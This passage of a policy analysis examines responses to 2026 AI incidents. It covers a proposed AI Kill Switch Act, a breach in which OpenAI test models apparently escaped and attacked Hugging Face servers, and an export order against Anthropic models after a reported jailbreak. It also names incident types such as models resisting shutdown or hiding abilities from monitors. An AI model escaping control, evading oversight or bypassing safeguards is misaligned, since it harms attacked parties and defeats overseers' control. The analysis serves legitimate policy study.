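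The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped 13 July, 1:07 p.m., before the public knew of the Hugging Face breach but when the attack was already ending. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The Virtualization & Cloud Review headline *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* therefore gets the order wrong.

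Lieu and Moran can't have written the draft in response to OpenAI's breach, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed the breach yet. An earlier event may have prompted them. In their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they also complain that in June the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to block two of Anthropic's models. The main terms of the introduced bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), match those of the 13 July draft. The breach seems to have changed how the sponsors promoted the bill much more than what was in it.

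### What the bill would require

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system and offer it to outsiders, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency within 90 days of enactment.

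Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. DHS would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving services that depend on it to a backup.

Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or hiding its actions or abilities from the people monitoring it. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The last category is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

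After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order anything from a slowdown to a full shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

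### Whether the breach would have counted

Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill targets systems that companies offer to outsiders.

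The bill's text leaves more room for argument on both points. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", which hardly describes an attack on another company's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could say the models were still taking the test. The bill might also cover the unreleased model. The condition about outsiders helps define which companies are covered, and OpenAI would presumably meet it through its older products. The definition of a covered system mentions only computing cost. The other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). So the exemption would have given OpenAI a good argument for not reporting the breach, but a court or regulator might have rejected it.

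The power to order a shutdown would have helped little in any case. Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before anyone knew which company's models were behind it, so DHS would not have known whom to order. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, argues that lawmakers should require monitoring instead because, he says, AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off. The breach makes his claim about seizing computers less reassuring, but it supports the case for monitoring, since OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its models had escaped.

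The bill would probably not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. Under the bill, DHS could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident, and a weakness that researchers had found would not normally count as one.

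The sponsors nevertheless announced that their bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". That sentence in a press release was enough to couple the bill to the breach, in Kingdon's sense, because a model had got out of control and the bill was about switching models off. Reporters and supporters accepted this loose fit, but it would become a serious fault if the bill passed and the next company to lose control of a model during a test said it had nothing to report. The sponsors could fix this with a short amendment stating that the exemption ends when a system leaves the test environment.

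### Rival bills

Moran had another bill that fit the breach better. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), in a draft stamped 23 June, would give AI developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department if a model tried to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access to other systems. The bill excludes behaviour that arises solely from a test designed to produce it, provided the model isn't in regular use and the behaviour doesn't suggest that it would act similarly in regular use. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, but presumably not to produce an attack on a real company, so Moran's bill would probably have required a report. The bill also covers near misses that only luck prevented from doing serious harm.

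*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring reports of unexpected or dangerous behaviour before it does harm, including behaviour by unreleased models.

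Several other federal proposals competed for attention by the autumn.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks, and states lose some of their power to regulate AI |
| Energy Department testing bill | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | The department tests advanced AI and assesses risks such as loss of control |
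| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | Developers build in a way for people to shut a system down, which companies control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (R) and Josh Gottheimer (D) | A federal standards agency writes standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents |
| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I) | A ban on building artificial superintelligence |

The hardest dispute was over preemption, meaning federal law overriding state law, and it began long before the breach. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported that in December 2025 lawmakers refused to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.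 On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep more protective state laws, but there was no bill text by the end of the month.

The Senate was divided over preemption too. In September its Republican majority leader, John Thune, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They had not released the text, but the bill built on similar legislation they had got through committee in the previous Congress. Thune was unsure whether it would gain any support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

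### Attention without votes

Some experts thought that the breach might bring regulation. Kahn and Forlini report that security specialists had long expected Congress to need a "Three Mile Island for AI", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, before it acted. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the breach would be enough by itself, but thought that a series of such shocks might be. On 6 August Lieu told CNBC (2026) that further hacks by AI agents had made the bill more urgent, and the following week he published an opinion article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026).

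A second opportunity came in September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the AI industry had to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Associated Press then asked members of Congress whether they would act, and that both parties said nothing would move. Senator Rick Scott listed the unfinished business, including a budget. Senator Mark Warner said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," which suggests that neither the breach nor the industry's warnings had been enough to make Congress act.

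Some of the most powerful Republicans also opposed new rules. According to Roll Call, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that America would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". A bill that gave DHS more power over AI companies therefore had little chance of a vote in the House, even with a Republican co-sponsor.

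On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the November elections as "essentially shut". Kennedy planned to ask the Senate that day to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can stop. The bill would give companies, not the government, control of the shutdown mechanism. Kennedy considered the bill the only idea that could pass soon, but the Senate blocked it.

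### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, which opened a political window. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the next day, said they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Hashim doesn't think AI decided the elections, but he expects the result to lead to a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, probably with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 seats, Democrats would need only four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require.

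The president is a much bigger obstacle. Before the elections, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even on Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat, particularly if AI companies tone down their opposition, but he admits this is uncertain.

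Democrats can do some things without the president. Bracy (2026) points out in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. Covino and colleagues had listed questions for Congress about the July breach, such as how OpenAI had secured its test and how often models try to get out. In 2027 a committee could force OpenAI to answer them, and the answers might help legislators write a better bill.

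At the start of December 2026, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, where it had been since July. On 9 November Lieu said that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats. If Congress doesn't, the bill will expire in early January and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Its prospects should then be better, because House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November, which will give him a say in what the House does first.

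### California's earlier bills

California had already shown that a failed AI bill could lead to a law even without a disaster. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to make developers of the most expensive AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in risky settings.

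Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these into a narrower bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Several of the measures and thresholds in the two bills reappear in the Kill Switch Act.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026 draft) |
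|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost over $100 million | Yes, along with a limit on the amount of computing | Replaced by the amount of computing alone | Yes |
| Revenue over $500 million | No | Yes, for the main duties | Yes, from the covered system |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 15 days |
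| Published safety plan | Required | Required | None |
| Yearly outside audits | Required | Dropped | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | None |

SB 53 kept the disclosure requirements for companies and dropped most of the proposed limits on what they could do. Wiener also dropped a provision that would have let the state sue a company over a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The new law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

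The Kill Switch Act has SB 1047's $100 million threshold and shutdown requirement, and SB 53's $500 million threshold and 15-day deadline. Its drafters may have chosen the same round numbers independently, but both bills were well known and would have been natural to copy. If the drafters did copy them, the shutdown requirement, one of the requirements Wiener dropped to get a law, was back in a bill less than a year later.

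Copying can spread mistakes too. New York and Illinois have the same definition of a reportable incident as California, so one badly drafted paragraph left a gap in all three states. The people who wrote it had no incident like the July breach to test it on. Anyone drafting an AI law now could spend an afternoon testing its definitions against the facts of that breach before publishing them.

### What the prepared bill gained

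Having a draft ready let Lieu and Moran introduce their bill within two days of OpenAI's announcement. They probably couldn't have written its appeals, penalties and graduated responses in that time. The timing also won them attention. Politico had the text before the introduction (*House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026), and five advocacy groups supported the bill from the first day.

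It's harder to show that the speed brought a law any closer. Kennedy brought his proposal forward about eight weeks later and got it to the Senate floor, further than the Kill Switch Act had gone. The obstacles in Congress were the Republican leadership, the dispute over state laws and a full calendar, and an early draft couldn't remove any of them. California's sponsor, by contrast, had no crisis to use, but he knew what the governor objected to and had a year to rewrite the bill.

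By December the bill had attracted publicity and provided text that later bills could reuse, but it had not become law. That is a poor result if the policy window was the summer of 2026. But it was too early to call the bill a failure, because Congress passed its cyber reporting law 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public, and less than five months had passed since the July breach. If Democrats pass a shutdown requirement in 2027, the election will probably be a bigger reason than the breach. The July draft would still save them some work, but its testing exemption would need to be rewritten first.

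## When companies and executives decide within days

In June, the Commerce Department took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market in about a day, without a vote, a hearing or a published rule. AI companies can change their own policies just as quickly. Congress, by contrast, had passed no AI law in response to the July breach by December. Kingdon studied decisions that involved Congress, so his theory may not apply when a cabinet secretary or a chief executive can act alone.

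### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against such use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, with fewer safeguards. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company who told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

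On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were among those who tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

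At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

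The two sides disagree about what went wrong. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the threat. The company understood the technique to be essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

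Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave eight older or rival models the same task, and all eight could do it, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars to protect. But the government published no evidence for its view, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against Anthropic's results.

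### An export rule written for other purposes

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation requires (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its staff therefore already knew the document, which needed only one signature, and could change the product and customers it covered within hours.

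Export controls fitted the problem badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. The letter also treated use of a model on an American server as an export. The Commerce Department had taken a different view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, presumably because its members thought the department lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

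Rozenshtein notes that the letter's limits on Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter also undercut the president's own programme for selling American AI abroad. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend and negotiated with the government for more than two weeks. The company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies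 regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same thing.

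Nobody had such a scale on 12 June. An outside group would have had almost no chance of influencing Friday's decision, but over two weeks to offer a tested scale to people who badly needed one. Outsiders can have much longer to influence the terms for lifting a rushed order than to influence the order itself.

### A voluntary framework, signed ten days earlier

On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which seemed to rule out what his administration did ten days later. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which AI systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies had 60 days to work out the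 details. Section 3(c) added that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The executive order itself began as a ready-made text. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had seemed about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, and had invited AI executives, before it abruptly postponed the event. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable changes in the signed version. The commerce secretary gained a consulting role, and the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Because the rest of the text was ready, the White House could settle the dispute over access by changing the number of days.

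Other ideas had been circulating in Washington. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed that companies give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, access to models with new abilities a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute noted that this needed no new law. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had talked in May about a security review resembling drug approval. The signed order is closer to Ball and Frazier's proposal. But Anthropic says it worked with the administration for ten weeks while officials developed their approach, so the order had several possible sources.

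Section 3(c) did not prevent the June letter, because Commerce was relying on export law, not the new order. Companies could still infer from the letter how voluntary the framework would be. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wide release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the result licensing in all but name. The centre often criticises the president, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion the day OpenAI began its limited release.

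Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

The previous administration took much longer to issue its main AI order. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the order included a plan for the Commerce Department to collect companies' red-teaming results, which might have helped officials judge Amazon's claim. However, Anthropic was already voluntarily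 letting CAISI test its models, so a lack of data may have mattered less than the lack of an agreed way to use it.

A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order on the first day in office. A group that gets its proposal into an order should therefore treat the success as temporary and keep a bill ready.

### Decisions inside AI companies

Companies can adopt some measures that would have almost no chance of passing in a legislature. Anthropic's ban on needless cruelty to its models took effect within weeks of its announcement, while no legislature has passed anything similar. On 29 October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI (2026) organised the guidance around five values, including honesty, human agency and faithfulness to human intent, and dropped much of the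 detailed advice on style. It argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

A sentence in such a document could affect hundreds of millions of conversations, and unlike a bill, it doesn't have to pass a second chamber or survive a veto. A proposal on how models should treat requests to help someone seize power, for example, could be two paragraphs and a set of test cases. An outsider who has never met the staff who write the document will probably have more luck reaching them through a researcher at the company or an organisation that already tests its models.

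A limit on the pace of AI development is much harder for one company to adopt, since its rivals could overtake it. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

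Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without improving its perplexity.

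The public exchange took four days, but the idea of slowing down was already familiar. Both companies had discussed it earlier in the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, and a public letter had urged people to prepare to "pace the frontier". The executives still lacked an agreed measure. A research group that had already tested several measures, and knew which were hard to cheat on, could have sent its results to Kaplan or Pachocki that week. A group that started work on 30 November would have missed the public exchange but probably not the negotiations, because competitors rarely settle such an agreement in a few days. The companies might also need legal advice on whether antitrust law lets them agree to hold back their products.

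Investors and business partners also have access that most researchers lack. Amazon had a stake in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and could call the treasury secretary, so its report reached both Anthropic and the government within a day.

### Private windows or none

The June order looks like the product of a policy window, because politics would normally have blocked it. Ten days earlier the president had disclaimed mandatory licensing, and restricting a popular American product would have divided his party. Then a jailbreak report gave officials a problem to address, export law gave them a way to act, and months of hostility between the administration and Anthropic made the order politically easier. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous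 weapons. On this view there was a policy window, but only people who could contact the decision-makers directly could use it.

The opposing view is that Kingdon's theory explains very little here. His three streams were hardly separate in June, when the same few officials judged the problem, chose the tool and had the authority to use it, all within a day. The older garbage can model seems to fit better, because the solution existed for other reasons and the participants happened to be available that Thursday night. Allowing windows to be private also risks circular reasoning, since a researcher can then claim one lay behind any sudden decision and never has to count the windows that led to nothing.

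Whether "window" is a useful word depends on what normally blocks the decision. Something had held the administration back until June, so the word fits the moment when that changed. Nothing comparable stops OpenAI from revising its Model Spec on any working day, so a group with a proposal for that document can try to persuade someone at the company without waiting for a crisis. An agreement between companies on pacing is closer to Kingdon's case because competition usually blocks it, and a shock that frightened all the leading companies at once could remove that obstacle for a while.

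Court filings in the Legion case or congressional subpoenas might reveal other occasions when officials considered restricting a model and decided not to. Comparing those occasions with June would test the idea of private windows by showing whether officials acted then because they had a legal tool ready or because the target had bad relations with the administration.

### The arithmetic of speed

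Fast decisions become more valuable as AI progress speeds up, because more progress happens while a decision is pending. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a scenario in which a century's progress happens in a decade. At that tenfold speedup, a bill that takes 12 months to pass would span ten years of progress at the old rate.

| Process | Time taken | Progress in that time at ten times the old rate |
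|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning to the export order | About 1 day | 10 days |
| Export order to the end of controls | 18 days | 6 months |
| Access before release under the June executive order | Up to 30 days | Up to 10 months |
| Time allowed to design the voluntary framework | 60 days | 20 months |
| ChatGPT's release to the 2023 executive order | 11 months | Just over 9 years |
| A bill that takes a year | 12 months | 10 years |
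| Discovery of the SolarWinds hack to the cyber reporting law | 15 months | 12.5 years |

At that speed, drafting the 2023 order would have been like starting work on rules for social media in 2004 and finishing in 2013. The evaluators who examined Anthropic this autumn estimated a speedup of about two on well-defined tasks, so in the year it takes to pass a bill, the company would make two years of progress on such tasks.

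The table measures how out of date a proposal may become, but the policy window also limits how long officials have to act. Politicians might stay interested in an AI accident for six months however fast the technology moves, because people's attention need not speed up with it. Officials must therefore be able to find, adapt and authorise a proposal before the window closes, and its content must still make sense after the progress made in the meantime.

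Suppose officials need two days to find a draft, five to adapt it and seven to get approval. Those 14 days are too long if the window lasts a week. AI tools might cut the first two steps to a single day, but the process would still take eight days and miss the window. Because approval would take seven of those days, preparation should concentrate on powers that someone already holds and on settling lawyers' objections beforehand.

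The June letter easily passed the time test because staff knew the form and Lutnick could sign it. On 10 June, two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. His proposal was highly relevant, but it couldn't have passed the time test because it needed an act of Congress.

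### Documents that could be ready in time

**Draft orders.** An executive order or agency letter can pass the time test if the authority behind it already exists. The draft should include the exceptions, which are easy to forget in an emergency. Lutnick took two weeks to exempt Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted American partners. A template written in May could have exempted both from the start and set an expiry date.

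**Legal memos.** A memo can set out for an official which powers apply to which event, how likely a court is to block each one, and what milder steps are available. Rasser proposes a ladder of responses that would have been useful in June. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a fix and closer monitoring, a more serious one would lead to limits on who can use the model, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with these powers. Until it does, lawyers could work out which of these responses existing law allows. For example, Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category in the export rules, which Commerce could use to publish the same technical threshold for every company.

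Companies can decide in advance how they will respond to an event, as Anthropic has begun to do. It has promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. Such a rule saves the hours executives would otherwise spend arguing about whether the event is serious, but it works only if the people on duty have permission to act when the chief executive is unavailable.

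Some people in AI policy want every organisation in the field to keep a runbook, a list of specific tasks for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it twice a year. A good entry would name the official to call, the person who will call and the document to send, because a vague plan to fly to Washington and talk to everyone uses up the first day. Writing the runbook also reveals gaps while there is time to fill them. If the plan for a stolen model is to brief the national cyber director but nobody in the organisation knows anyone in that office, somebody can arrange a meeting before a theft happens.

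Some anecdotal evidence suggests that planning of this kind helped groups respond to the July breach, but nobody seems to have tested it properly. Runbooks also risk false alarms. If a group wrongly tells every official it knows that the decisive crisis has arrived, those officials may not return its calls the next time. Starting too late is probably the more common mistake, because people hesitate to look alarmist.

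### Accountability

Decisions that a few people can make in a day are also hard for anyone else to check. Amazon's private report led to a worldwide shutdown, and Rasser notes that it is unclear whether any third party had checked the findings. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Legion, which had no chance to object beforehand, told a court that losing access threatened its survival. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any later administration can now use the same tool against any company it dislikes.

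The secret framework could also be abused in other ways. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, gives the Republican National Committee early access to the best models as a "trusted partner" but excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders could not easily find out without published rules or a list of partners.

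Company decisions have a similar weakness. People outside OpenAI can't vote on its Model Spec or appeal it, whereas voters can eventually remove a president and a court can strike down an executive order. The company can also reverse a good rule as easily as it adopted it. Customers and employees can leave, and journalists can complain. That pressure may be enough for a rule on tone, but it seems inadequate for a rule on whether an AI system will help a government watch its citizens.

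Checks before a decision take time, so emergency powers usually leave some until afterwards. Under Rasser's plan, an agency would have 72 hours to examine a claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish unclassified reasons, and the order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. The agency would have to produce a full written finding within 30 days, with review by the courts. The June controls ended after 18 days, so the 30-day deadline might not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner. But the 72-hour examination might have prevented the shutdown if CAISI's testers had found, as Anthropic did, that older models could produce the same results.

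People who prepare documents for such moments share some of the responsibility. If they pass a legal memo privately to a friendly official, the official may be able to use it quickly, but a judge could be the first to examine it critically, after the damage is done. Publishing the memo early lets other lawyers find its mistakes, though it also gives opponents time to organise. For a power to switch off an AI system that hundreds of millions of people use, early publication is usually worth the political risk. An exception is a memo that would reveal an unpatched security flaw, which its drafters could show to a few independent experts instead.

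## Designing a set of proposals for uncertain futures

A group that prepares draft laws and legal memos has to decide which ones to write before it knows what the crisis will be. A cyberattack, an attempted coup and an arms race call for different measures, and experts disagree about which will come first, so betting on the most likely event is risky. Planners in environmental policy and water management have faced similar choices for decades and have developed methods for them. With robust decision making, they test options across many possible futures to find where each option fails. With adaptive pathways, they arrange measures in a sequence and agree in advance which signs should trigger a switch.

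### Searching for the futures that break a plan

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out robust decision making, a method for problems of "deep uncertainty", where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are or how to value them. Analysts who use it look for an option that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures, whereas conventional analysts choose the option that does best under the most likely forecast.

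Analysts first list the options, the uncertain factors and the measures of success. A computer then calculates how each option would perform in hundreds to millions of possible futures, and searches for the futures in which that option does worst. The analysts study these failures, design a better option and test it the same way.

Their main example was how to keep economic growth from wrecking the environment during the 21st century. The options were policies to raise the "decoupling" rate, the rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls. A plan called Slight Speed-Up, which raised that rate by one percentage point, looked good when judged by conditions in rich countries. But on a measure that covered the whole world and the environment, it failed badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit fell. A much more ambitious plan, Crash Effort, did well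 in those futures but was an overreaction in futures where the problem would largely have solved itself. Each of the 16 fixed plans they tried failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

Plans that set milestones and adjusted later policy to meet them did better. Lempert and colleagues added another layer of adjustment to produce a plan called Safety Valve, which did well in nearly all futures, though a computer search still found a few in which it failed. They considered probabilities only after that, asking how likely the bad futures would have to be for a rival plan to become the better choice. Officials can discuss that question without first agreeing on a forecast.

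These results come from a simplified model of the world economy. They show that the method can expose weaknesses in a plan, but not that it helps governments make better decisions. AI policy has no comparable model, since nobody can simulate what a licensing law would do during a race for superintelligence. People would have to score their proposals by judgement, which they can do on one sheet of paper if they consider only a few futures.

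### Regret

Lempert and colleagues compare options by their regret, a measure they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. Regret is the gap between an option's result in a particular future and the best result that any available option would have had in that future:

Regret of option *j* in future *f* = (best score of any option in *f*) − (score of *j* in *f*)

Suppose a small policy group is considering a licensing bill for advanced AI, a draft executive order, and a treaty text. It worries about three possible futures: a public disaster, a secret leap in AI ability inside one company, and a race between states. It scores each proposal from 0 to 10 in each future, allowing for the chance that officials would use it.

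The bill scores 10 after a disaster, when Congress might vote for it, but only 1 if the public knows nothing about the leap and 0 if states are racing. The order is always of some use, though never perfect, because a president can sign it after a private briefing. The treaty helps mainly in a race. The table gives each score with the regret in brackets.

| Prepared proposals | Public disaster | Secret leap | Race between states | Maximum regret |
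|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 10 (0) | 1 (6) | 0 (9) | 9 |
| Order | 6 (4) | 7 (0) | 4 (5) | 5 |
| Treaty | 2 (8) | 1 (6) | 9 (0) | 8 |
| Bill and order | 10 (0) | 7 (0) | 4 (5) | 5 |
| Order and treaty | 6 (4) | 7 (0) | 9 (0) | 4 |
| Bill and treaty | 10 (0) | 1 (6) | 9 (0) | 6 |

If the group can prepare only one proposal, the order has the lowest maximum regret. If it can prepare two, and officials use whichever is better when the time comes, the order and the treaty are the best pair, even though the treaty is a poor choice by itself. Adding the bill to the order leaves the maximum regret at 5, because neither helps much in a race.

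#### Changing the scores

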